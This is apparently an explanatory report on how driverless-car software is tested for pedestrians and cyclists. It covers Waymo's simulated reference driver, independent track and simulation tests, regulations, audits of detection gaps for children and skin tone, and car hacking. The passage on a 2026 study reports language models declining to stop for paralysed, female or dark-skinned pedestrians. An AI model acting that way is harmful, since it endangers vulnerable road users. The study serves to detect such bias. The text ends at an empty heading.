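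## How developers and outside testers test for pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo tests its software in thousands of dangerous scenes before releasing it, yet a release that made its cars drive past stopped school buses reached the whole fleet. Every testing method misses some failures. A scene in which a child runs into the road from behind a parked car is useful for comparing the methods, because testers use it often and it resembles the crash in Santa Monica.

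### A dummy child on a closed track

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a standard test in which a child-sized dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles. The dummy's movement is timed so that the middle of the car's front will hit it if the car doesn't brake. The dummy is soft and looks like a person to cameras, lidar and radar. Euro NCAP designed the test to check whether automatic emergency braking works in cars with human drivers.

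When Waymo tried the test on its own car, the car detected the dummy waiting beyond the parked vehicles and slowed down before the dummy came out, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*. The car also slowed for the parked vehicles themselves and for a junction on its map. To create the emergency the test was designed for, the team parked two more vehicles in the way, blocked the gaps underneath, covered the track's signs and deleted the junction from the map. The car then avoided the dummy at all five speeds they tried, from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph).

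The early slowing is probably the more valuable result, since a car that has already slowed needs much less room to stop. The clean record in the altered test is harder to interpret because Waymo edited the map its car relied on. Schnelle and colleagues acknowledge that a special map could make such a test unfair or unrepresentative, even if nobody meant to cheat.

Track tests also cover few situations. The road is flat and smooth, and the dummy crosses in a straight line at a set speed, whereas a real child may stop halfway or turn back for a ball.

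### Supervised driving and replay

On public roads, companies first test with a trained driver who takes over when something looks wrong. This reveals situations that test designers had not thought of. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation ended in a collision after another road user did something surprising. According to Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 106 of these cases, about a quarter, matched nothing in the company's library of test scenes, so Waymo added new scenes.

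Road driving is a poor way to test how an automated car responds to a child who runs out from a hidden spot. Children seldom run out in front of any one car, and when one does, the test driver rightly brakes, so nobody learns what the software would have done.

Engineers replay the recorded sensor data through the software to see what it would have done if the test driver hadn't taken over. But people in a recording can't react to the simulated car. If the software brakes later than the driver did, the recorded child keeps running, when a real child might have frozen. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a partial solution. If the simulated car's path would overlap someone else's, a model of human behaviour replaces that person's recorded movements, so that a driver behind, for instance, brakes or swerves after a delay. The result then depends on how accurate the model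 is. If it makes a child jump back too quickly, the simulation shows a near miss instead of a collision, and the car looks safer than it is.

The camera images also show only what was visible from the route the car actually took. Newer software might have approached more slowly or kept further from the parked cars, and so seen the child from another angle and perhaps sooner, but the recording doesn't contain that view.

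### Invented scenes and generated worlds

In 2022, Waymo most often built simulated tests from scenes staged on a track. Staff acted out a scene at safe distances while a car recorded it. Engineers could then change people's positions and speeds in software until the car had to make an emergency manoeuvre. If a scene was too dangerous or impractical to stage, they built it entirely in software.

Varying a few details of one scene quickly produces too many versions to test them all. Ten values each for the child's speed and starting point, the car's speed and lane position, the height of the parked vehicle and the brightness of the light make a million versions. Kusano and colleagues therefore test a sample they consider representative. They also don't test every possible appearance of a person or object, and rely on separate tests of the perception system for differences in appearance.

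In 2025 and 2026 several companies introduced simulators that use a neural network trained on recordings to generate scenes instead of assembling them from parts. The network produces the images a car's cameras would capture, frame by frame, and changes them as the car moves. The chipmaker Nvidia released Cosmos, a family of such models, in January 2025. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator that produces lidar data as well as images and is built on Genie 3, a general world generator from Google DeepMind. Baidu has also launched an AI model that simulates roads for its robotaxis.

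With a generator like this, an engineer could put the child behind a parked car on almost any street, at dusk or in the rain, without staging anything. But the generator can make mistakes that no real street contains, such as a child who changes size between frames or a lidar echo that doesn't match the picture. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, also point out that recordings of traffic contain few emergencies, so models that learn from them struggle to reproduce how people behave in one. A generated child may therefore be least realistic in an emergency. If the car hits the child, engineers have a possible fault to check on a track, but stopping in time is weaker evidence because the generator may have made the scene too easy.

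### Fatal crashes, driven again

Reconstructed crashes avoid one weakness of invented scenes, since they really happened. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it might take more than 10 billion miles of driving to show statistically that automated cars prevent deaths. Instead of waiting for that much driving, the researchers looked up all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They had enough information and a suitable road map for 72 of them. In each of those 72, they replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

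Sixteen of these involved a pedestrian and four a cyclist, and the software avoided all 20 collisions. In six of the pedestrian cases, it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, for example by running a red light or drifting out of the lane, so it mostly just had to drive normally. The other ten were harder, and in nearly all of them the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk or against the lights.

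The drivers in fatal crashes are a poor sample of drivers in general. Police reported that many of those in Chandler were impaired, so outperforming them is a low standard. Human crash records also can't contain mistakes that only software makes, such as the one that caused Cruise's car to drag a woman. The simulation can include only what investigators recorded. For some of the crashes, Scanlon and colleagues did not know what other traffic was around or whether it had blocked anyone's view. If a reconstruction of the child's crash left out the parked car, the software would see the child much earlier than the real driver could have.

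### Waymo's attentive human driver

Waymo judges whether its software reacts well enough by comparing it with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a simulated human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Kusano and colleagues note that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

Waymo's researchers based its response time on how quickly a danger becomes obvious. They watched videos of real crashes and near-crashes and marked the first moment when something contradicted what the driver would have expected, then the moment when the danger was clear. They call the time between the two the ramp-up time. For drivers approaching the back of another vehicle, 36 real events gave this line of best fit, in seconds:

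response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the same line applied to pedestrians, NIEON would respond 0.63 seconds after a child appeared all at once. If it took a second to become clear that a child on the pavement was going to run into the road, NIEON would respond 1.1 seconds after the first sign. Waymo fitted separate lines for other kinds of conflict. It also gives NIEON a faster response in scenes with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, which makes the comparison stricter for the car, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the figures.

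NIEON then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second. The simulation also runs versions in which it brakes while swerving left or right, and keeps whichever of the three turns out best, though a real driver would have to guess which to choose.

Waymo uses NIEON in its collision-avoidance tests, which cover emergencies that other people start. The test set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenes, and 48% of them included a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo had found that crowds of pedestrians were about 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, so it added scenes in which someone leaves a group and enters the road. In other scenes, a scooter rider veers out of a crosswalk or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. The Chandler set already included pedestrians coming out from behind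 parked cars.

The engineers sort the scenes into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the software must have no more collisions, and no more serious collisions, than NIEON in each group. For most people outside a car, a collision counts as serious if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 10%. For a child the threshold is 1.5%, because the injury estimates don't account for age and the lower part of the car is more likely to hit a child.

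The software passed on both measures. Kusano and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 6,000 scenes with pedestrians and cyclists ended in a collision, so readers can't tell whether it passed easily.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reran the fatal crashes in Chandler in simulation with NIEON. In the 16 simulations where the car needed to brake or swerve hard, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Both avoided every collision that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, so Waymo's advantage came entirely from crashes at junctions.

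### What the comparison leaves out

The software passes or fails on a group of scenes as a whole. It could hit a child whom NIEON would have avoided and still pass, as long as it avoided another collision in the same group that NIEON did not. The test also doesn't weight scenes by how often they occur, so the results can't predict a crash rate.

The tests count collisions and likely injuries, not broken traffic laws, so they would not count a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. This may partly explain how a bad release could get through, although Waymo has other tests and has not published that release's results in them.

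The comparison with NIEON can't show whether the automated car was going too fast, which is a bigger gap for the child behind the parked car. NIEON takes over only once the emergency has begun, at whatever speed and position the automated car has chosen. In the earlier example, a woman steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 25 mph, and the car hits her at about 13 mph. With a response time of 0.63 seconds, NIEON would hit a child at that distance at about 18 mph, so the car would do better than the attentive human. At 20 mph, both would have stopped in time. Waymo's 14 mph claim about the Santa Monica crash has the same limitation.

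Waymo found that a new software release had more simulated collisions than the previous one in a group of scenes where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. This change also altered when NIEON reacted, and the new release still met the standard. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. That may well have been right, since passing close to a pedestrian is risky even when there is no collision. But the decision went against the collision count and relied on the engineers' judgement of what safe driving is.

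In June 2026 Waymo introduced a more elaborate reference driver called ReD. According to Waymo (2026), ReD can represent a careful driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency, which would partly fill the gap. In the research behind it, the simulated driver assumes that others will follow the rules, adds up its surprise when they don't, and makes a new plan once the total passes a threshold.

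Schumann and colleagues tested this model against human drivers in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. They tuned the model by hand on the first two, and it also reproduced much of what people did in the third. No situation involved a pedestrian or cyclist, so the results don't show how well the model would represent someone driving past parked cars with a child behind them.

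### The University of Michigan's independent test

Researchers at the University of Michigan have built a test that needs no access to a car's software. They tried it on Autoware, an open-source system for Level 4 driving, and published a first account in 2025. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

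The first part resembles a driving test for people. It covers 14 basic skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and responding to someone crossing the road. The researchers vary the difficulty of each skill by how hard the car must brake. They base the scale on records of human driving and leave out cases beyond what people have managed. They run every case three times, and a system that has a collision in any run fails that skill.

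Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk in 150 runs, but it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs when there was no crosswalk. The researchers had bypassed its sensors and given the software everyone's exact position, so the fault must lie in how it predicted the pedestrian's movement or planned its response, not in detection. Uber's test car in Tempe also had trouble with someone crossing away from a crosswalk, although its software worked differently.

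The six failures out of 14 differed widely in degree. Autoware failed at unprotected left turns because of collisions, but these happened in fewer than 3% of runs, far below 79%.

In the second part, the software drives laps through simulated traffic on a copy of Mcity, the university's test track. Crashes in normal traffic are so rare that the researchers would need an enormous number of laps to measure the crash rate, so they make the other drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do and then correct for it. If real drivers make a certain dangerous move once in 100,000 opportunities and the simulated ones make it once in 100, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right crash rate on average, provided that the researchers know how often real drivers make such moves.

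Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, compared with about one per 330,000 miles for human drivers in the same area. Other vehicles made the dangerous moves, and the crashes that Liu and colleagues describe were all between vehicles, so this part of the testing reveals little about pedestrians. It also uncovered a bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

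These results are for Autoware, free software that researchers use because they can get hold of it, and don't describe Waymo, Tesla or any other commercial fleet. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system. Its simulated crash rate works out at 3,000 per million miles, while Waymo's reported rate in 2026 was below six. The two figures are based on different definitions of a crash, but no difference in definitions could explain a gap that large.

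The researchers also put a Tesla Model 3 on the real track, running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, and sent a child dummy across its path away from any crosswalk. The car avoided the dummy in all five runs at about 20 mph, but five runs are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 45%. The software was an older version of a Level 2 system, not the one in Tesla's robotaxis. The test did show that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, since the researchers attached only a precise GPS receiver to the Tesla.

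The track version of this test is more useful than the simulated one for the hidden-child scenario. In simulation, software that receives everyone's position directly can detect a child behind a parked car unless the testers withhold the child's position. Liu and colleagues suggest adding sensor simulators such as Cosmos, which would help but also introduce the uncertainties of generated scenes.

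### What the law requires

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal test covers how a driverless car as a whole behaves around pedestrians. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that NHTSA recommends testing how automated cars respond to emergencies that others cause, but this recommendation is not binding. A 2024 federal rule sets pedestrian tests for automatic emergency braking in new passenger vehicles, with an original deadline of September 2029. In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. California requires companies to certify that they have tested their cars under controlled conditions similar to those in which the cars will operate, so companies largely choose which scenes to test.

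The European Union requires official approval before a fully automated car goes on sale. Under its 2022 rules, the authorities audit the company's safety evidence and test the car on tracks and roads. The car must handle scenes with pedestrians and cyclists.

United Nations rules apply in the many countries that have adopted them, but not in the United States. Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems for motorways, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. That requirement doesn't cover a child hidden behind a parked car. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation for automated driving. It relies on a company's documented case that its system is safe, backed by audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

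UN rules also use the idea of a "competent and careful" human driver to decide which crashes a car should prevent, and Regulation 157 offers two simulated drivers for this purpose. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful these simulated drivers are. The choice of driver model can greatly affect the verdict on a car. In one set of simulated crashes where another vehicle cut in, one reference driver avoided 38.5% of the frontal collisions and another avoided 81.8%, so a car that avoided 60% would do better than the first but worse than the second.

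Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, but contains no specific pedestrian test. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. China's 2021 trial rules require companies to pass closed-track tests, including tests of how the car responds to pedestrians and cyclists, before they test on public roads.

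### Who chooses the scenes and the pass mark

Much of the detailed evidence in this field comes from companies that designed, ran and scored tests of their own software. Waymo employees developed NIEON, chose the 13,000 scenes and decided how strict the comparison should be. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that companies disclose little about such tests and that outsiders often can't see the details. A company could pass by leaving out scenes that its software handles badly, even unintentionally, because engineers tend to test for the dangers they have already thought of.

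Waymo's researchers reply that they build the library from public crash records, studies of how ordinary people drive and their own road tests, and keep adding to it. They also argue that a standard set of track tests would be worse. Schnelle and colleagues found that the existing tests, without changes, were too easy for their car, and warn that passing them could create false confidence. On the pass mark, Waymo has released the research code for its newer reference driver under a non-commercial licence, and is working with regulators and SAE on how to use such models.

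The objection to existing track tests is convincing, but it justifies harder independent tests rather than leaving the tests to the companies. Releasing the code is a concession, since other researchers can now check whether the reference driver behaves like a careful person. They still can't check how Waymo's cars compare with the reference driver, because they would need the scenes and the results.

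An independent body could choose test scenes from a pool that companies had never seen, and change them each year. It would need each company's help with the map of the track, and would have to check that nobody had adjusted the map to suit the test. A simpler step, which Waymo could take without waiting for a regulator, would be to publish how fast its software approached in scenes with a child behind a parked car, and how often it hit the child.

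## Audits of whether some people are detected less reliably

Crash reports leave out most details about victims, and companies don't break down their published test results by who was in the road. To find out whether automated cars are more likely to miss some groups, outside researchers have tested pedestrian detectors on street photographs. Their most consistent result is that detectors miss children much more often than adults. A widely reported gap in detection between dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians almost disappeared when the researchers who found it revised their paper.

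### How a gap can mislead

A detector's miss rate is the share of people in a set of images that it fails to find:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people missed + people found)

The gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates, in percentage points. If a detector misses 30% of children and 10% of adults, the gap is 20 points, and the detector is three times as likely to miss a child as to miss an adult.

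Distance can create a gap or hide one. The table gives invented figures for two detectors, each tested on groups A and B.

| Detector | Group | Share near the car | Missed when near | Missed when far | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | A | 80% | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Even-handed | B | 50% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Biased against B | A | 60% | 5% | 40% | 19% |
| Biased against B | B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

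An unbiased detector can appear worse at detecting group B just because more of B's members were far away, and a biased one can appear better at detecting B because nearly all of them were close. Lighting can distort a comparison in the same way if one group appears more often in night photographs.

Unlike conditions in the scene, body size is a characteristic of the person. If a detector needs a figure at least 50 pixels tall, and a 1.7-metre adult reaches that height in the image at 34 metres, a 1.1-metre child reaches it only at 22 metres. A car travelling at 35 mph, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 25 metres to stop, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child at about 15 mph. If researchers compared only children and adults of equal height in the image, the detection gap might disappear, but the child on the road would be in just as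 much danger.

### The 2019 study of skin tone

The concern about skin tone began with Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They sorted pedestrians in BDD100K, a large set of American driving images, into light-skinned and dark-skinned groups. Skin tone was hard to judge in small figures, so they kept only people who took up at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people in the main test. They ran eight versions of two common detectors on this group.

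Researchers count a detector's box around a person as correct if it overlaps enough with one drawn by a human. They then calculate average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. When Wilson and colleagues required a 75% overlap, the detectors averaged 67.1 for light-skinned people and 55.9 for dark-skinned people. When they required only 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

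The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. For a car, that is a much smaller fault than missing someone, though an inaccurate box could make its estimate of a pedestrian's position slightly wrong.

The gap remained after the researchers excluded people who were partly hidden. At night it reversed, with higher scores for dark-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 of them. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned people, so the researchers tried giving the dark-skinned examples more weight. Tripling their weight raised the strict score from 53.5 to 58.3 for dark-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for light-skinned people.

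Wilson and colleagues warned that their sample was small. They calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. They were somewhat reassured to see the same pattern in many models and in the larger set of training images. But the models were all tested on the same few hundred people, so the repeated pattern is weaker evidence than it seems.

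Later papers have sometimes repeated the result inaccurately. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study as finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. That figure matches the study's gap across all images, day and night, for a detector trained on BDD100K. In the study's night images alone, scores were higher for darker-skinned people.

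### Children, and a skin-tone gap that shrank

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, is the largest audit by age, sex and skin tone. It tested eight detectors, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Annotators labelled 20,115 people by age and 16,070 by sex, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or mostly hidden. Another 3,513 people already had skin-tone labels.

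The table compares the average gaps in the first version of the paper with those in the revised one.

| Groups compared | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

The 7.52-point average came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, whose miss rates were 31 and 28 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. The average gap for the other six was about a quarter of a point. In the revised version, those two detectors no longer do worse with dark-skinned people. On images without rain, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned people and 3.5% of dark-skinned people.

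YOLOX's miss rate for adults also fell by about half between versions, from 27% to 13%. The other three general-purpose detectors improved too, while the four pedestrian detectors hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that the team changed how it ran or scored the general-purpose detectors, and that the original gap came from the earlier procedure.

The revised result doesn't prove that detectors treat skin tones equally. With 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, a single detector that misses about a quarter of them could have a true gap of three or four percentage points in either direction without it showing in the results. Wilson and colleagues labelled the same numbers of people in their training images, so the two studies' samples are not independent. Both studies tested only fairly large figures, and both largely leave out the case people worry about most, a dark-skinned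 person far away on an unlit road.

The finding about children is much stronger. In the first version, all eight detectors missed children more often than adults in all four datasets, and 30 of those 32 differences were statistically significant. The revised paper reports a gap of about 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found the same weakness in older kinds of detector.

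A detector that is more accurate overall can still have a larger relative gap between children and adults. In the revised paper, Faster R-CNN was one of the best detectors overall, missing about 5% of adults, but it missed 26% of children, or five times the share. PRNet was far worse for both groups, missing 44% of adults and 61% of children, but the share of children it missed was only about 1.4 times the share of adults.

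Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, since both children and the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. They repeated the comparison with as few as 20% of the adults to check that the small number of children (591) had not distorted the result, and the gap barely changed. But removing adults at random leaves the adult miss rate about the same, so this check could not show how much of the gap comes from size. Measuring that would require comparing children and adults of the same height in the image.

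The gap for women appeared mostly at night. In the first version, it was almost zero by day and 3.5 points at night, and the revised version also reports a larger gap in dim light.

### Posture, mobility aids and fog

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested whether detection varies with people's posture and the direction they face, rather than with who they are. Their sample was much larger, with 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed 22% of people on average. They missed people standing with their legs straight and together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking posture. People crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side, and the detectors missed people seen from that angle 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away.

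When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher than when it was visible, compared with about 5 points for an eye, ear or nose. All these gaps remained when the researchers excluded people who appeared smaller in the images, so distance alone does not explain them.

The confidence threshold that engineers choose can also widen a gap. For a detector called F2DNet, the gap between the two leg postures was 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 points at 0.75. A company that raised its threshold to reduce false braking could make the car less reliable at detecting some people without changing the detector.

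These failures are mostly situational, since anyone can stand still at a kerb. But a group faces greater risk if its members are more often in situations where detection is difficult. For example, parked cars more often hide children's legs and much of their bodies.

Real photographs rarely show two different people in the same spot and the same weather. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) therefore used the driving simulator Carla to change a pedestrian's skin tone, sex or build and add fog or darkness. They also tested their detector on real photographs. Skin tone and body size both affected detection, but the effect depended on who else was in the scene, how bad the weather was and how far away the person stood. Simulated skin may not reflect light as real skin does, so the method is better at separating causes than at estimating how large a gap would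 be on the road.

Much less is known about disabled pedestrians. Driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, put wheelchair users in the same category as other pedestrians, according to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026). An auditor therefore can't pick them out without relabelling the images. One earlier collection of more than 17,000 images does label people with mobility aids, but it covers only indoor places such as hospitals, as *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes.

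Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes outdoors and labelled about 28,000 images. The best of seven detectors scored 49.5 out of 100, even after being trained for this task. It is hard to judge danger from this score, because it also drops when a detector confuses a cane user with a walker user, and a car should brake for either. The people in the images were also graduate students acting the part, filmed from a pole four metres high. The dataset can't show whether a car is more likely to miss a wheelchair user than someone walking at the same distance.

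### Reflective clothing and braking at night

Track tests measure what a whole car does, including whether it brakes. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety sent an adult dummy across the path of three 2023 cars travelling at 25 mph in the dark. The researchers varied the dummy's clothes and the crosswalk lighting. They were testing automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, so the results don't show how robotaxis perform.

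The table shows how much of its speed each car lost on average with its headlights on low beam. A car that stopped in time lost 100%.

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
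| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips on its arms and legs. The strips, like those on roadworkers' clothing, help human drivers recognise a moving person. The dummy's size, path and speed stayed the same, so the clothing must have caused the difference. David Kidd, who wrote the study, thought the moving strips had probably confused the sensors, but IIHS could not say exactly why.

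The Subaru stopped in every run but one, which shows that a car can stop for someone in such clothing. The two cars that failed would most endanger roadworkers and emergency crews, who have to wear it.

Automatic braking for pedestrians at night has improved from a low base. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that only four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating in the institute's new night test, while more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reported that cars avoided none of the collisions in AAA's night tests in 2019 and 60% in 2025, when AAA tested only four vehicles. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

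### Whether the audits apply to robotaxis

The main objection to the photographic audits is that they test the wrong equipment. They use publicly available detectors that receive one camera image at a time, while most robotaxis also use lidar, radar and tracking, and their companies train the detectors on far more driving data. None of the audits examined cyclists separately.

Extra sensors should greatly reduce the danger, but they may not make it equal for all groups. Suppose a camera misses 10% of group A and 20% of group B, while lidar misses 5% of each. If their errors are independent, both sensors will miss 0.5% of group A and 1% of group B. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to half a point, but members of group B are still twice as likely to go undetected.

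Tracking can increase the ratio between the two groups' risks. If the car loses someone only after three camera misses in a row, and the misses are independent, it loses 0.1% of group A and 0.8% of group B. The gap is again tiny, but group B's risk is now eight times group A's. Real misses tend to persist from frame to frame, so the true ratio would probably be lower.

How well lidar compensates for a camera's failure depends on the cause. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should help with poor street lighting and with skin tone. It helps less with size, because fewer laser pulses land on a child than on an adult at the same distance. Pathiraja and colleagues also argue that cameras remain critical in cars with lidar because they provide much richer detail. Tesla's robotaxis have no lidar, so for them the objection depends on tracking and better training.

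Robotaxi operators could settle much of the question of whether their cars detect some people less reliably, but none publishes miss rates by age, sex, skin tone or disability. Waymo's simulated tests already use a stricter injury threshold for children, so the company can separate children from adults in at least some of its results. It could publish how far away its cars first detect each group without revealing how the detector works. Until a company publishes such data, the audits are a good reason to suspect that robotaxis also detect children later than adults, but they can't show how much later.

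### Unequal yielding

A car that detects everyone equally well could still give way to some people less often. Human drivers do this in at least some places. In a field experiment in Portland, Oregon, Black and white men in identical clothes took turns trying to cross at the same crosswalk while observers recorded what drivers did. The experiment covered 88 crossings and 173 drivers, according to NITC, a transport research centre at Portland State University. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as passed the white men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer, according to *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, a report on the follow-up research.

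The experimenters did not record the drivers' race or sex and could not tell where the bias came from, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk* notes. Each group had only three men, so some of the difference might also come from how particular men stood or walked.

A later experiment in Las Vegas had mixed results. At a crosswalk in a high-income area, drivers stopped for a Black woman waiting at the kerb 55% of the time and for a white woman 47% of the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). But cars that fail to stop for someone already in the road are the greater danger, and more cars drove through this crosswalk while the Black woman was in the road than through one in a low-income area. For the white woman, the two crosswalks did not differ significantly, according to Denning's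 *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*.

A robotaxi that gave way without regard to race would improve on the Portland drivers in these experiments, even if its detector was slightly worse for some people. But software that learns from human drivers could also learn their bias.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested this possibility with general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They wrote descriptions of 3,157 real scenes in which someone was about to cross, then added a detail about that person and asked the models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3's answer was to stop in 92% of scenes when the description didn't mention the pedestrian's sex, 61% when the pedestrian was described as a woman, and only 10% when the pedestrian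 was described as paralysed.

The other three models nearly always stopped. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for at least 99.6% of pedestrians with each of the other disabilities tested. Most of the differences for GPT-4o, an older and much larger OpenAI model, were too small to distinguish from chance.

Yoldas and colleagues also showed photographs to models that can interpret images. One of them, Qwen-2.5-VL, chose to stop for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned. This test is weaker because the people stood in different scenes and the model itself guessed their skin tone. GPT-4o's safeguard against profiling people made it harder to audit for bias, because it would not guess such traits and the researchers had to leave it out.

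None of these models drives a robotaxi, and a model that stops for 7% of people about to cross would be useless in one. The written test is also artificial, since a car's cameras don't supply a sentence saying that a pedestrian is paralysed. But the test changes only the person in each scene, and robotaxi companies have yet to publish such a comparison. On average, the models stopped more often when they had no information about who the pedestrian was, so a partial remedy could be for developers to remove such details before the software decides.

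## Security research and the risk of cars being used as weapons

Even a car whose software treats everyone alike could be used to hurt someone. An attacker might drive it remotely, mislead its sensors or the software that reads language, or ride in it while committing a crime. Security researchers have taken remote control of production cars with human drivers, but most of their work on deceiving automated cars has used photographs, open-source detectors and small robots. No public report confirms that anyone has hijacked an automated car and driven it at a person.

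### Remote control

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St. Louis. Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the experiment, was driving. They worked from a house about ten miles away, through the mobile connection of the Jeep's entertainment system. On the highway, they stopped the engine from driving the wheels. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days.

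The Jeep had no automated driving, and Miller and Valasek could steer it only in reverse. They could have caused a crash on the highway but could not have aimed the car at anyone. A year later they steered at speed, using a laptop plugged into the car.

An intruder could do more with a driverless car than with a conventional one, because its computers already control the steering, brakes and accelerator at any speed. Someone who replaced the driving software could in principle do whatever that software does. Manufacturers guard against this with cryptographic signatures, so that a car rejects any update the company has not signed. The most serious threat may therefore come from an insider or someone who has broken into the company's systems, because they could send every car a malicious update through the channel used for safety fixes.

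A stolen login for a remote agent would be much less useful to an attacker, because agents can move a car only slowly, if at all. That limit restricts an intruder only if the car itself enforces it, rather than relying on the agent's software.

No researchers have publicly shown that they can drive a commercial robotaxi remotely. That may be because robotaxis are secure, but few outsiders can get one to test, unlike a Jeep, which anyone can buy.

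### The Wuhan stoppage

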